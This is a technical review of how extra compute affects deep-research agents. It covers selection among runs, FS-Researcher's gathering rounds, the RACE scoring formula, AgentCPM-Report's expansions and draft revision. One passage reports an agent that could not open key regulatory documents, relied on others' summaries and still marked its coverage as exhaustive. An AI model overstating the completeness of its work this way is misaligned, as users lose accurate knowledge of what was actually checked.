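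The same thing presumably happens with rubrics. Almost every report meets the easy criteria, while other criteria are met by only one report in ten. We would therefore expect report scores to rise more slowly with each doubling even if reports responded to compute just as short answers do. To show that reports respond differently, the slowdown has to be clearly sharper than on short answers, and on ResearchRubrics this was true only for MiniMax.

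### Why choosing one report does not work

On BrowseComp, choosing the most confident answer worked better than choosing the most common one. With eight MiniMax runs, choosing the most confident answer scored 70.7%, less than a point below AggAgent, while choosing the most common scored 60.7%. The difference was larger with GLM, at 51.3% against 32.7%.

On reports, the same rule did almost nothing:

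| Model | ResearchRubrics, one run | Most confident of eight | HealthBench-Hard, one run | Most confident of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 37.5% | 37.7% | 8.7% | 9.9% |
| Qwen | 40.5% | 42.4% | 12.9% | 13.0% |
| MiniMax | 40.0% | 39.0% | 9.7% | 8.8% |

Lee and colleagues found that the agents' stated confidence had essentially no correlation with their scores on either of the benchmarks graded by rubric. On BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, the agents were clearly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. This difference was smaller on HLE and DeepSearchQA.

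Chen and colleagues measured calibration error, but selecting the best output only requires that better outputs come with higher confidence. An agent that overstates its confidence by 40 points every time has a large calibration error, but its most confident answer may still be the best one to keep.

A report has no list of clues that an agent could use to estimate its confidence, and it is unclear what 80% confidence in an analysis of social media would mean.

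Better selection among the runs would bring only limited gains. Lee and colleagues also tested a version of AggAgent that reads the runs with the same tools but must pick one of them unchanged. It was sometimes competitive on the short-answer benchmarks but did far worse than full AggAgent on both rubric-graded ones. They attribute this to the merits of a report being spread across the runs. A wrong BrowseComp answer usually has nothing worth keeping, but a mediocre report may contain the best treatment of one of the rubric's topics, which is lost if another report is chosen.

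The pass@8 figures fit this explanation. Always picking the best of the eight reports would have gained 10 to 12 points over a single run on ResearchRubrics. Qwen's synthesized reports gained almost nine, and any realistic method of picking one of the original reports would probably gain less.

Even those 10 to 12 points are probably too high, because pass@8 takes the highest of eight rubric scores, and grading errors can inflate that score. If all eight reports were equally good and the grader's errors had a standard deviation of five points, the highest score would be about seven points too high on average. Lee and colleagues do not report grading the same text several times, so the size of these errors is unknown.

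The grading certainly contains some error, though. GPT-4.1, which graded HealthBench-Hard here, agrees with physicians somewhat better than the average physician does (0.71 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect), according to figures in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). For ResearchRubrics, Lee and colleagues had to add an instruction because the original grading prompt was unreliable on criteria with negative weights.

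AggAgent's scores do not have this upward bias, because the grader scored each new report once and nobody picked the highest result. Its measured lead over pass@2 on HealthBench-Hard therefore understates its real lead, and the bias may explain part of the gap between AggAgent and pass@8 on ResearchRubrics.

### Short answers that an agent cannot easily check

AggAgent came close to a perfect selector on BrowseComp but not on HLE or DeepSearchQA. With eight MiniMax runs, it scored 2 points below pass@8 on BrowseComp, 12 below on HLE and 17 below on DeepSearchQA. The pattern was the same for the other two models.

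With MiniMax, AggAgent achieved 91% of the gain available from perfect selection on BrowseComp, 54% on HLE and 39% on DeepSearchQA. It achieved 50% on HealthBench-Hard and 56% on ResearchRubrics. By this measure, HLE and DeepSearchQA look more like the rubric-graded tasks than like BrowseComp, even though their answers are short.

This is probably because the agent has trouble checking these answers without the answer key. On HLE, it may need as much expertise to judge an answer as to produce one. On DeepSearchQA, it can confirm that each country on its list belongs there, but it can't tell from this whether any are missing. To find missing countries, it has to go through all the small countries again, which is the original task. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) makes a similar point about predicting future events, where a system can't choose among candidate predictions by verifying them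 because the outcomes aren't known yet.

Lee and colleagues looked at the questions where at least one of MiniMax's eight runs was right but AggAgent still gave a wrong answer. In 13 of the 19 such questions on HLE, AggAgent found the right information in the runs and then misread or ignored it. It failed to find the relevant part of a run in only two. Misreading was also the most common problem on DeepSearchQA, at 58% of cases. (The paper lists 45 such questions for DeepSearchQA, but the gap between AggAgent and pass@8 is 26 questions, and most of the percentages fit 26.) Better search within the runs would not have fixed most of these errors.

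Synthesis could beat pass@8 by, for example, joining two incomplete lists. On the answer-key benchmarks it did so only once, when MiniMax combined GLM's runs on BrowseComp-Plus and scored 72.7% against a pass@8 of 72.0%, a difference of one question.

Gupta and colleagues report a scaling curve for DeepSearchQA that looks much better than AggAgent's. Their Gemini agent answered 67.2% of questions exactly right with one sample, 74.5% with two, 81.7% with four and 85.7% with eight. But they do not say how they combined the samples. If they counted a question as correct whenever any sample was correct, the curve shows pass@K, and a user without the answer key would get fewer correct answers. For MiniMax on the same benchmark, pass@K rose from 54.4% to 82.7%, but AggAgent's final answers reached only 65.3%.

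## More rounds of source gathering before the report is written

An agent can spend extra compute on a single growing collection of sources, looking for gaps and searching again, instead of making several parallel runs. In *FS-Researcher*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving one system three, five or ten rounds of source gathering before it wrote its report. The average score rose with each increase, but by less than two points in total. The gain looks so small partly because of how the score is calculated.

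### Gathering first, writing afterwards

FS-Researcher keeps its material in files, so a long search does not overfill the model's context window. One agent searches the web, saves useful pages, writes notes that cite them, and maintains an index and a to-do list.

This agent begins each round by reading the files from the previous one and ends it by checking the collection against a fixed checklist. As part of that check, it tries to think of a question about the topic that the notes don't fully answer. It adds anything missing to the to-do list for the next round. Gathering stops when the agent runs out of rounds or finds nothing left to fix.

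A second agent, which has no web access, then writes the report from these files. It drafts an outline, writes one section per session, and checks each section and then the whole report. It can use an unlimited number of sessions.

Another round does not always fill a gap in the sources. In a log that Zhu and colleagues published, the agent was researching the law on driver-assistance systems. After the first round, it noted that it lacked key documents from United Nations and US regulators. In the second round, it could not open them. In the third, it used other organizations' summaries instead and marked its coverage as exhaustive.

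### Three, five and ten rounds

For the test, Zhu and colleagues ran the system with GPT-5 on ten queries drawn at random from DeepResearch Bench. These are the averages per query:

| | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cost | $6.10 | $8.16 | $12.54 |
| Searches | 28.6 | 38.4 | 66.3 |
| Pages read | 32.4 | 45.3 | 58.0 |
| Sources saved | 21.6 | 33.3 | 38.8 |
| Report length (characters) | 21,300 | 25,100 | 29,200 |
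| Comprehensiveness | 49.72 | 51.96 | 52.31 |
| Insight | 52.27 | 53.43 | 54.70 |
| Instruction following | 51.41 | 51.73 | 52.67 |
| Readability | 51.43 | 51.93 | 51.66 |
| RACE score (overall) | 51.18 | 52.37 | 53.05 |

Zhu and colleagues make a good case that test-time compute scales effectively in their system. They used the same model and writing procedure at every budget, so the extra compute went into gathering sources. Scores on three of the four quality dimensions rose with both budget increases, probably because the agent found more sources and the reports cited about twice as many of them at ten rounds as at three.

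They attribute the small drop in readability after five rounds to the writing agent's use of denser, more technical prose when it has a larger collection. To test this, they had the model rewrite the ten-round reports with more context and less jargon, while keeping the main arguments. Readability returned to 51.92, almost exactly its five-round level, and the overall score rose slightly to 53.17. They left this step out of the standard system because they had based the rewriting instructions on what they saw on this benchmark.

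Both changes in readability are only about a quarter of a point, so they are weak evidence of a trade-off or of a way to fix it. DeepConsult, a different benchmark, gives stronger evidence of a trade-off. It uses a model to compare reports on business questions with OpenAI's Deep Research reports. On a sample of 20 queries, FS-Researcher with Claude Sonnet 4.5 won every comparison on comprehensiveness, but on writing quality it won 20% and lost 38%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the weaker writing result to the many technical terms and citations in its reports.

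Zhu and colleagues' BrowseComp result addresses the suspicion that FS-Researcher does well only because it suits model graders. On 100 randomly chosen questions, it scored 68.0% with GPT-5 and 55.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper lists 54.9% and 43.9% for the same models in their developers' own agents. The developers' figures cannot come from 100 questions, even averaged over three runs, so they probably come from a different set of questions. A lead of 11 to 13 points still suggests that the system is good at finding information. But Zhu and colleagues did not vary the number of rounds on BrowseComp, so the result does not show that ten rounds find more than three rounds do.

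The gains on reports also shrank quickly. Going from three to five rounds cost an extra $2.06 per query and added 1.19 points, while going from five to ten cost another $4.38 and added 0.68. New sources became harder to find. The increase from three to five rounds took about 10 extra searches and 13 extra page reads and added 12 saved sources. The increase from five to ten took 28 extra searches and 13 extra page reads and added between 5 and 6.

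Comprehensiveness followed the same pattern, rising by 2.2 points and then by 0.35, while insight rose by 1.2 and then 1.3. If those figures are reliable, the later rounds added little coverage but still improved the analysis.

### How the RACE formula shrinks a gain

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains tasks from 22 fields. Half of the tasks are in Chinese and half are in English. Experienced practitioners and researchers with doctorates proposed the tasks, and the mix of topics follows that of about 44,000 real user requests.

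RACE grades a report on the four dimensions in the table above. For each task, a model weights each dimension and writes criteria for it. Another prompt removes the citations from the report, and the grader then reads it alongside a reference report on the same task and scores both from 0 to 10 on each criterion. Google's Gemini Deep Research produced the reference reports in April 2025, and Zhu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader in their test.

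Du and colleagues added the reference because a grader that saw one report at a time tended to give everything a high grade. If *T* is the report's weighted average grade and *F* is the reference's, the score on a scale of 0 to 100 is:

RACE = 100 × *T* / (*T* + *F*)

Turning the formula round recovers the ratio of the grades from a score *R*:

*T* / *F* = *R* / (100 − *R*)

For FS-Researcher this gives:

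| Rounds | RACE score | Report's grade relative to the reference's | Report's grade if the reference received 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.18 | 1.05 times | 8.4 |
| 5 | 52.37 | 1.10 times | 8.8 |
| 10 | 53.05 | 1.13 times | 9.0 |

Between three and ten rounds, the implied grade rose by nearly 8%, but the RACE score rose by less than two points. These conversions are approximate because the formula applies to individual tasks, while the published scores are averages over tasks.

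Near a score of 50, a 4% improvement in a report's grade adds about one point. Individual reports can differ by much more than the averages do. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) gives an example of two reports on how the world's wealthiest governments invest, which scored 53.56 and 45.23 for comprehensiveness. If the reference received the same grade both times, the better report's grade was about 40% higher.

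Du and colleagues advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences between scores, but proportional differences understate the gain. A score of 53.05 is only 3.7% higher than 51.18, which is about half the percentage difference between the grades those scores imply.

The formula makes real improvements look small, but it shrinks grading errors by about the same factor, so an 8% gain is no harder to distinguish from noise after the conversion than before.

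The formula also doesn't explain why the gains slowed down. Converted back to grades, the gains were 4.9% over the first two extra rounds (about 2.4% per round) and 2.8% over the next five (less than 0.6% per round).

### The highest possible score

The ten-point scale might explain some of the slowdown, though. A perfect report receives 10 on every criterion, so the highest possible RACE score is 100 × 10 / (10 + *F*):

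| Reference's grade | Highest possible RACE score |
|---|---|
| 7 | 58.8 |
| 8 | 55.6 |
| 9 | 52.6 |

FS-Researcher's ten-round average of 53.05 is possible only if the reference scored below 9 out of 10 on at least one query. If the reference scored 8, the ten-round reports averaged about 9 and could gain only 2.5 more RACE points, compared with nearly six if the reference scored 7.

Zhu and colleagues publish only the relative scores. Without the underlying grades, it is unclear how close their reports came to the top of the scale, and whether the ten-round reports received higher grades or the references received lower ones. The grader compares the two texts before scoring them, so a reference may receive a lower grade beside a strong report than beside a weak one. A lower reference grade would raise both the report's relative score and the highest relative score it could get.

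Other systems have scored well above 53. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report 58.03 for DuMate-DeepResearch. By the formula, the reference must have received about 7.2 or less, even if every DuMate report was perfect. Their grader may have been stricter than the one Zhu and colleagues used. According to *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026), the benchmark's official grader is now GPT-5.5.

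The reference reports stayed the same when the grader changed. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) still uses the Gemini reports from April 2025 in its September 2026 evaluation. As agents improve, more of them will score above 50, where the formula compresses gains slightly more and the ceiling is closer. Two systems could then score less than a point apart even when a reader would notice the difference between them.

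### Ten queries, longer reports and one grader

With ten queries, a difference of 0.68 points between five and ten rounds could easily be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues report scores averaged over three test runs, but not how much the scores varied between runs or queries. If two runs with the same budget typically differed by three points on a single query, their averages over ten queries would typically differ by about one point. Averaging three runs at each budget would reduce this to just over half a point, which is not much less than the 0.68-point gain.

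The choice of queries also affects the score. With three rounds of gathering, the system scored 51.18 on the ten queries and 52.76 on all 100 tasks. That gap of 1.6 points is almost as large as the gain from three to ten rounds, which suggests that the ten queries were somewhat unrepresentative. Each budget used the same ten, so the gap does not bias the comparison between budgets, but the gain from extra gathering could be larger or smaller on the other 90 tasks.

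Zhu and colleagues also tested a cheaper version, in which a smaller model summarized web pages before the gathering agent saw them. This cut the cost of gathering from $3.77 to $2.00 per query and barely changed the overall score, which went from 51.18 to 51.14. The instruction-following score rose by 0.64, but there is no obvious reason why summarized pages should help an agent follow instructions, so changes of that size in a single dimension are probably mostly noise. The test also shows that cost is a poor measure of useful work, since summarizing saved nearly as much as going from three rounds to five adds.

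The overall rise from three to ten rounds is more convincing than either step alone, since three dimensions improved at both steps. But it has at least two possible explanations: the extra rounds may have improved the research, or the model graders may have favoured the ten-round reports for being 37% longer than the three-round reports. Zhu and colleagues could have separated these explanations by having the agent write from the ten-round collection at the three-round length, but they did not run this test.

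They also relied on a single model as the grader. Du and colleagues found that RACE and human experts preferred the same report in 71% of pairs, while the experts agreed with one another in 68%. But those reports came from four different agents, and ranking reports from different agents is probably easier than ranking one agent's reports at three budgets.

Human evaluation would have been practical. Du and colleagues' experts took about an hour and a half to evaluate four reports. At that pace, three experts could each have evaluated all thirty reports from the three budgets in about 34 hours combined.

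All five people who designed DeepResearch Bench also worked on FS-Researcher, and the system's checklists largely overlap with the benchmark's criteria. The checklists are used to find gaps in coverage, passages that list facts without explaining why they matter, and missed requirements. These checks are sensible for any report, but they also direct extra compute towards the qualities that RACE rewards.

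Guidance on what to look for may matter more than the amount of searching. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) finds that more research activity does not reliably raise report scores without targeted guidance. In FS-Researcher, each round starts with a list of what the previous round failed to find, so extra rounds add some guidance as well as more searches.

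### The way the system writes affects the score more

Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, keeping GPT-5 and three rounds:

| Version | RACE score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.76 |
| Without to-do lists, logs or organized folders | 48.69 |
| Whole report written at once | 47.63 |
| One agent gathers and writes in the same session | 42.41 |

The baseline here is the score on all 100 tasks, although the paper says these experiments use the ten sampled queries. If the other three versions ran only on those ten, the fair baseline is 51.18 and the losses are 2.5, 3.6 and 8.8 points. Each loss is still larger than the 1.9 points gained from seven extra rounds of gathering.

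The version that writes the whole report at once is the most informative because it used notes and sources that the full system had already collected. It still scored 4.9 points lower than the full system on comprehensiveness and 8.8 points lower on insight. The report evidently omitted much of what the agent had found, or included it with little analysis. More sources would do little to help an agent with this problem.

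Writing in sections also uses more compute than writing once, so this result suggests that, after three rounds of gathering, extra compute may help more when used for writing than for further searches. It is not evidence against test-time compute in general. Zhu and colleagues don't give the lengths of these reports, so the sectioned reports may have done better partly because they were longer.

Extra rounds did not make up for a weaker model either. GPT-5-mini scored 46.63 on the ten queries with a limit of ten rounds, while GPT-5 scored 51.18 with three. GPT-5-mini cost less, at $2.51 per query against $6.10 for GPT-5.

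### Two shortlists of insurance companies

One query asked for a comparison of the world's ten strongest insurance companies. The report had to cover their finances, reputation, growth, dividends and prospects in China, and then choose the two or three companies most likely to have the largest total assets in future. Zhu and colleagues present it as a case study of how reports improve with more gathering:

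| Rounds | Notes | Saved sources | Excerpt from the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47 | 24 | Lists the ten largest insurers by assets, including Allianz, China Life, Ping An and Manulife |
| 5 | 75 | 55 | Chooses Allianz, China Life and Ping An |
| 10 | 98 | 59 | Chooses AIA, Allianz and Manulife |

They describe the reports as becoming better supported and more systematic with more rounds. The three-round report offered little comparison on each measure, the five-round report explained its method, and the ten-round report weighed the companies' strengths against one another. The ten-round report also replaced two of the three companies recommended in the five-round report, and they do not comment on this change.

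There is no answer key for deciding which list is better, and because the question is about the future, even an expert could only judge the reasoning. The choice in the five-round report is at least closely tied to the question. The report's argument is that the three companies already rank first, third and fourth by a measure of assets, and the report also includes evidence about Allianz's capital and dividends.

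The ten-round excerpt gives capital ratios for eight insurers. These ratios measure how well a company could absorb losses rather than how large it is likely to become, and they are not directly comparable because they come from several countries' regulatory systems. The report then recommends the companies most likely to rank highly in "future total assets and overall strength", which is broader than what the user asked for. AIA is not on the three-round report's list of the ten largest insurers by assets. It may still be a good choice if it grows quickly, and the full report may argue for it well, but the additional evidence may also have drawn the agent away from the question about assets.

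RACE would not necessarily penalize this. A grader can give a high mark for a detailed comparison of capital ratios without deciding whether the ratios support the recommendation. The readability score for this query did fall, from 59.3 at three rounds to 55.5 at five and 54.8 at ten. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to technical terms and dense citations. The technical terms are a plausible cause, but the benchmark removes citations before grading, so the citations should have had little effect.

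The insurance query is also unusual. After ten rounds the agent had 98 notes on it, while the average across the ten queries was about 20 files other than saved sources. If the insurance query was one of the ten and those files are mostly notes, the other nine averaged about 14 notes at three rounds and 12 at both five and ten. Their saved sources increased from about 21 to 37. So on most queries the agent may have kept collecting pages without writing more notes about them.

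## More rounds of drafting and deepening

FS-Researcher finishes gathering sources before it starts writing, so its writing agent cannot look for more material when a passage is thin. Other systems alternate between writing and searching. *AgentCPM-Report* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that drafts a report, picks the section most in need of more detail, and researches and writes new subsections for it. In tests that set the number of these expansions at 0 to 15, the agent's scores rose until about the ninth and then levelled off.

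### Drafting sections and then splitting them

AgentCPM-Report uses a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for an organization to run on its own computers with private documents. The agent begins with a broad search, then writes an outline with only top-level section titles and a short plan for each. For each section, it writes a search query based on the user's request, the section's plan and the draft so far, then writes the section from what it finds.

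The agent then rereads the whole draft and either stops or expands one section. To expand a section, it adds subsections to the outline, then researches and writes them in the same way. It cannot expand the same section twice or go deeper than three levels, and in normal use it must stop after 12 expansions.

Each expansion takes a good deal of work. On average, the finished system makes 8.6 expansions per report and produces 6.5 top-level sections and 33 subsections, so each expansion adds nearly four subsections. At this rate, a report would have 6 or 7 sections with no expansions, about 41 with nine and about 64 with fifteen, counting subsections. The model's download page, OpenBMB's *AgentCPM-Report* (2026), gives an average of 40 rounds of retrieval per report, or about one for each section or subsection.

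### From 0 to 15 expansions

In the forced-expansion test, Li and colleagues overrode the agent's decisions about when to stop and made it expand exactly *k* times, with *k* ranging from 0 to 15. The tasks came from DeepResearch Bench, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reports.

Scores rose steadily at first and began to level off at around nine expansions. Comprehensiveness and insight each improved by nearly six points. The RACE formula implies that the comprehensiveness grade rose from about four fifths of the reference report's grade to roughly equal to it. Li and colleagues don't list the values behind their curves, but the scale on the instruction-following chart covers only about two points, so that score changed much less.

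FS-Researcher gained only 2.6 points on comprehensiveness between three and ten rounds of gathering. Much of the difference between this and AgentCPM-Report's larger gain probably comes from their starting points. FS-Researcher already had about 22 saved sources per query after three rounds, while AgentCPM-Report with no expansions had only a short draft of its first outline. More research should help most when a system has done almost none.

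As with FS-Researcher, length could also explain part of the gain. A report with nine expansions has about six times as many sections as one with none, and Li and colleagues did not control for length.

### How the model learned when to stop

A large model can write good drafts and still be bad at deciding when a report is finished. Li and colleagues found that large models tended either to keep expanding the report indefinitely or to stop arbitrarily, so the researchers did not want their small model to copy a large model's decisions about when to stop.

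Instead, they had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model act as the teacher and expand each report 12 times. A model grader scored the draft after every expansion. They kept the teacher's work up to the highest-scoring draft, discarded the rest, and labelled that point as the correct place to stop. If a report scored highest after its seventh expansion, the training example ended there with the action "terminate".

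The small model then went through three stages of training. It first imitated 1,200 of these shortened examples. Next, it received rewards for individual actions, including a reward of 1 for making the same decision as the example about whether to stop and 0 otherwise. In the last stage, it wrote complete reports and received a reward based on their overall quality. The number of expansions it chose changed a good deal along the way:

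| After training on | 0–3 expansions | 4–6 | 7–9 | 10–12 | Average | RACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28% | 61% | 10% | 1% | 4.4 | 46.73 |
| Individual actions | 0% | 18% | 35% | 47% | 8.9 | 48.81 |
| Whole reports | 0% | 13.7% | 52.9% | 33.3% | 8.6 | 50.11 |

The final average is close to the point where the forced curve levels off, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the model learned a good stopping rule. The model clearly learned roughly how many expansions are useful on average. Whether it learned which reports need more than others is less clear, since a fixed limit of nine would also match the average. Showing that the rule adapts to each query would require it to outscore a fixed limit with the same average number of expansions, and the paper gives no figures for that comparison.

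The labels are also noisy. If a report stops improving after the sixth expansion, the later drafts are all about equally good, and the highest score goes to whichever one the grader happened to overrate. The label could then be "stop after the eleventh", even though the last five expansions didn't improve the report. Averaging several grades for each draft, or choosing the earliest draft within a point of the best, would have reduced this problem.

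Even so, after the imitation stage, a model trained on the shortened examples scored higher (46.73) than one trained on the same examples without the cuts (45.80). Li and colleagues do not say how many expansions the model trained on the full examples made, so better stopping may account for only part of the difference.

### What could cause the plateau

FS-Researcher scored 52.76 on the same 100 tasks with the same model as grader, so neither the topics nor the grader prevents a score above 50. This is evidence against the explanation that little is left to say about a typical topic after nine expansions. But FS-Researcher's lead may come mostly from better writing. On its ten sampled queries, FS-Researcher with three rounds scored about the same as AgentCPM-Report for comprehensiveness and insight, but seven points higher for readability.

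The model itself also matters. The last stage of training raised the RACE score by 1.3 points while the average number of expansions fell slightly, so the same 8B model wrote better reports without doing more research. But when Li and colleagues ran the larger, untrained 235B model with the same procedure, it beat the trained 8B model only on instruction following and readability. The two scored almost the same on comprehensiveness (50.33 for the 235B model and 50.54 for the 8B) and insight (52.79 and 52.64).

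That similarity may come from something the two models shared, such as their document collection. AgentCPM-Report searches a local collection of about 2.9 million documents rather than the live web. Roughly 2.7 million of these are abstracts of papers from arXiv, a repository for research in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields, and the rest are summaries of web pages. Physics and computer science abstracts would be little use for some DeepResearch Bench questions, such as the one about insurance companies, so the agent could run out of relevant material after nine expansions even if the web had plenty more. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the collection limits coverage, but they do not connect this with the plateau.

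The procedure would also produce smaller gains from later expansions. The agent first expands the section that needs it most, so by the tenth expansion it is adding detail to sections that were already adequate. The training examples had at most 12 expansions, so the last part of the forced curve shows the model working beyond the range it was trained on.

The grader is harder to rule out as the cause of the flat score. Gemini 2.5 Pro may not detect much difference between a report with 41 sections and one with 64, and Li and colleagues did not ask human readers to compare them. Readers might also prefer the shorter report, in which case quality would have fallen while the score stayed flat.

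Repeating the forced test with live web search and with a larger model would distinguish between some of these explanations. If the curve still flattened at nine expansions, the topics, the procedure or the grader would be the more likely cause. Until then, nine is best treated as the useful limit for one small model with one unusual collection, not as the amount of research a report needs.

### A benchmark with no room left

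On some benchmarks, the forced test could not have shown any improvement near the top of the curve. Li and colleagues also evaluated their finished system on 100 queries from DeepResearchGym, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. It received 100 out of 100 for depth, breadth and insightfulness. OpenBMB lists these scores beside those of other systems, along with the DeepResearch Bench readability scores in the last column:

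| System | Depth | Breadth | Insightfulness | Clarity | Readability (DeepResearch Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-Report | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.1 | 44.2 |
| WebWeaver with Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 90.5 | 49.8 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 99.9 | 99.7 | 97.5 | 90.7 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 98.1 | 97.4 | 89.0 | 84.9 | 47.2 |
| Claude Research | 96.9 | 96.6 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 44.7 |

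An average of 100 means that all hundred reports received full marks, so a later version of the system that did twice as much research could not score higher on depth. On DeepResearch Bench, OpenAI's agent averages 45.1 across comprehensiveness and insight, and Gemini's averages 49.5, but their depth scores here are less than two points apart.

AgentCPM-Report's writing also scores differently on the two benchmarks, with the highest clarity score in the table on one and the lowest readability score on the other. The queries, graders and criteria all differ, so the scores could both be right, but a claim that extra compute makes reports harder or easier to read could depend on the choice of benchmark.

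DeepResearchGym does have a more demanding measure. Ning, Coelho and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark on real Bing searches that had led people to open several pages, and their primary score measures how many of the main points from those pages a report covers. They found this the hardest part of the benchmark for the systems they tested. Li and colleagues report six scores for general report quality but not this one, so AgentCPM-Report may still have room to improve on DeepResearchGym.

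### Revising the whole draft

In *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead have the agent revise a complete draft after every search. They tested this on both reports and short answers. The name comes from diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with random noise and removing a little at each step. The system uses an ordinary language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "noise" is whatever is vague, missing or wrong in the draft.

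The agent first writes a research plan and a draft, relying mostly on what the model already knows. It then repeats three steps up to 20 times:

1. It compares the draft with the plan and writes a search question about a gap.
2. It searches with Google and writes a short answer from the results.
3. It revises the draft to add the new information or correct what was there.

At the end, the agent writes the final report from the plan, all the questions and answers, and the history of revisions.

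A second method, which Han and colleagues call self-evolution, produces several versions of an intermediate result and merges them. The agent writes five versions of each search question and three of each answer. For report tasks, a model grader also critiques the final report's helpfulness and comprehensiveness once, and the agent revises the report. For short-answer tasks, the agent merges five final outputs instead of using this critique.

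Han and colleagues added the two methods to a basic agent one after the other. The report scores below are win rates, the percentage of comparisons in which a model grader preferred the agent's report to one from OpenAI's Deep Research. LongForm Research is their own set of 205 real user queries. The short-answer scores are percentages of correct answers. GAIA contains practical questions that take several steps to answer, and HLE-Search is a sample of 200 HLE questions that seem to require searching.

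| Benchmark | Basic agent | With self-evolution | With draft revision too | Points per revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongForm Research (reports) | 39.4 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 0.41 |
| DeepConsult (reports) | 24.5 | 59.8 | 74.5 | 0.74 |
| HLE-Search (short answers) | 26.8 | 30.6 | 33.9 | 0.17 |
| HLE (short answers) | 28.6 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 0.25 |
| GAIA (short answers) | 61.8 | 63.0 | 69.1 | 0.31 |

The last column divides the gain from draft revision by 20, the maximum number of revisions. The real gain per revision was higher if the agent often stopped early.

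### Do reports gain more than short answers here?

These results seem to contradict those from parallel runs. Together, the two methods added 30 and 50 points on reports but only 6 to 7 on short answers.

But unlike accuracy, a win rate measures how often one report beats another, regardless of the margin, so a small but consistent improvement can change it a lot. Suppose a grader scored reports out of 100 and the difference between the two agents' scores varied from query to query with a standard deviation of five points. An average improvement of about four points would then raise the win rate from 39% to 69%, and about seven points would raise it from 24.5% to 74.5%. Win rates therefore make gains look large, while RACE scores make them look small.

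Self-evolution raised the win rate by 21.5 points on LongForm Research and 35.3 on DeepConsult, but it added only 0.8 to 3.8 points on the short-answer benchmarks. It had an advantage on reports because the agent revised them in response to criticism about helpfulness and comprehensiveness, the same two criteria the final grader used. Some of the gain may be real improvement, and some may come from learning to write what this kind of grader scores highly. The final grader was also fairly unreliable. It agreed with human raters on 60.8% of comparisons, while two human raters agreed with each other on 69.0%.

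The gain from draft revision is easier to trust because each revision responds to new search results rather than to a grade. Revision added 8.2 and 14.7 points on reports and between 3.3 and 6.1 on short answers. The correct answers on HLE and GAIA don't depend on a grader's taste, so the gains there suggest that using a draft to guide the search helps the agent find information.

Han and colleagues also report that after nine revisions, the agent's win rate was already 4.2 points higher than that of the self-evolution version, which had made all 20 searches. After 20 revisions, the lead was 8.2 points on LongForm Research and 14.7 on DeepConsult. The last eleven revisions therefore added about 4 points if the nine-revision figure is for LongForm Research, or about 10 if it is for DeepConsult. Either way, there is no sign that reports stopped improving after nine revisions.

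This is consistent with the plateau in AgentCPM-Report, because an expansion and a revision involve different amounts of searching. Nine expansions involve about 41 searches, while 20 revisions involve 20 rounds of searching, although each round includes several versions of the question. The agent that revises its whole draft may have stopped before reaching a plateau.

The gains per minute are less clear. Han and colleagues plot win rate against the logarithm of running time and argue from the steepening curve that their two methods give more improvement per unit of time than the simpler versions. On a logarithmic scale, however, a curve can steepen while the gain per minute falls. If going from 5 to 10 minutes added 10 points and going from 10 to 20 added 15, the curve would get steeper, but the gain would drop from 2 points a minute to 1.5. Google's *Deep researcher with test-time diffusion*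 (Han and Lee, 2025) makes the more modest claim that the system produces better reports than OpenAI's agent in the same amount of time. The comparison used OpenAI's 2025 agent, and both companies now have much stronger models.

### Later designs and the risks of revision

The agent in *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) refines its research plan as it learns more and then writes the whole report in one pass, rather than repeatedly revising a draft. Writing with all the evidence in view is meant to make the text more consistent. However, FS-Researcher scored several points lower when it wrote the whole report at once.

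*DiffResearch* (Gazzaev, Gavrilov and colleagues, 2026) uses a real diffusion language model, which refines many words at once instead of writing from left to right. The model finished 100 DeepResearch Bench tasks about six times as fast as a comparable ordinary model with the same procedure and prompts. An agent could use the time saved for more revisions, but this comparison does not test whether they would help.

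Repeated feedback can stop helping on short answers too. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered GAIA questions, received feedback from a verifier and tried again. Accuracy peaked at the fourth round, which the paper attributes partly to the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier wrongly rejects a correct answer, the agent may replace it with a wrong one in the next round. A plateau after a few rounds can therefore appear in any task where the feedback is unreliable.

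Revising a report can also damage parts that were already good. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested how well research agents revise their reports in response to feedback. In a trial with ten ResearchRubrics questions, OpenAI's o3-deep-research lost some of its coverage and citation quality under all three kinds of feedback. When the feedback was about content, the "break rate" was 19.1%, which presumably means that about a fifth of what the report had got right was wrong or missing after the revision. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but a loss of that size could easily cancel out the benefit of the new material.

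Both main systems in this section have some protection against this. AgentCPM-Report mostly adds subsections and leaves the existing text alone, though this makes its reports longer and longer. Han and colleagues' agent rewrites its draft up to 20 times, but it keeps every search answer and uses all of them for the final report, so it can restore a fact that an earlier revision dropped.

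## Comparing systems that search more with systems given a larger budget

In the tests of FS-Researcher and AgentCPM-Report, researchers varied one system's budget and measured the effect. Benchmark papers more often compare different systems, and each system's model determines how much it searches. The systems that do more searching often score higher, but that can happen even if the extra searching adds nothing. Extra searching can also help even when the runs that use more of it don't score higher. Two papers from 2026 illustrate these problems.

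### Twelve systems on everyday and office research

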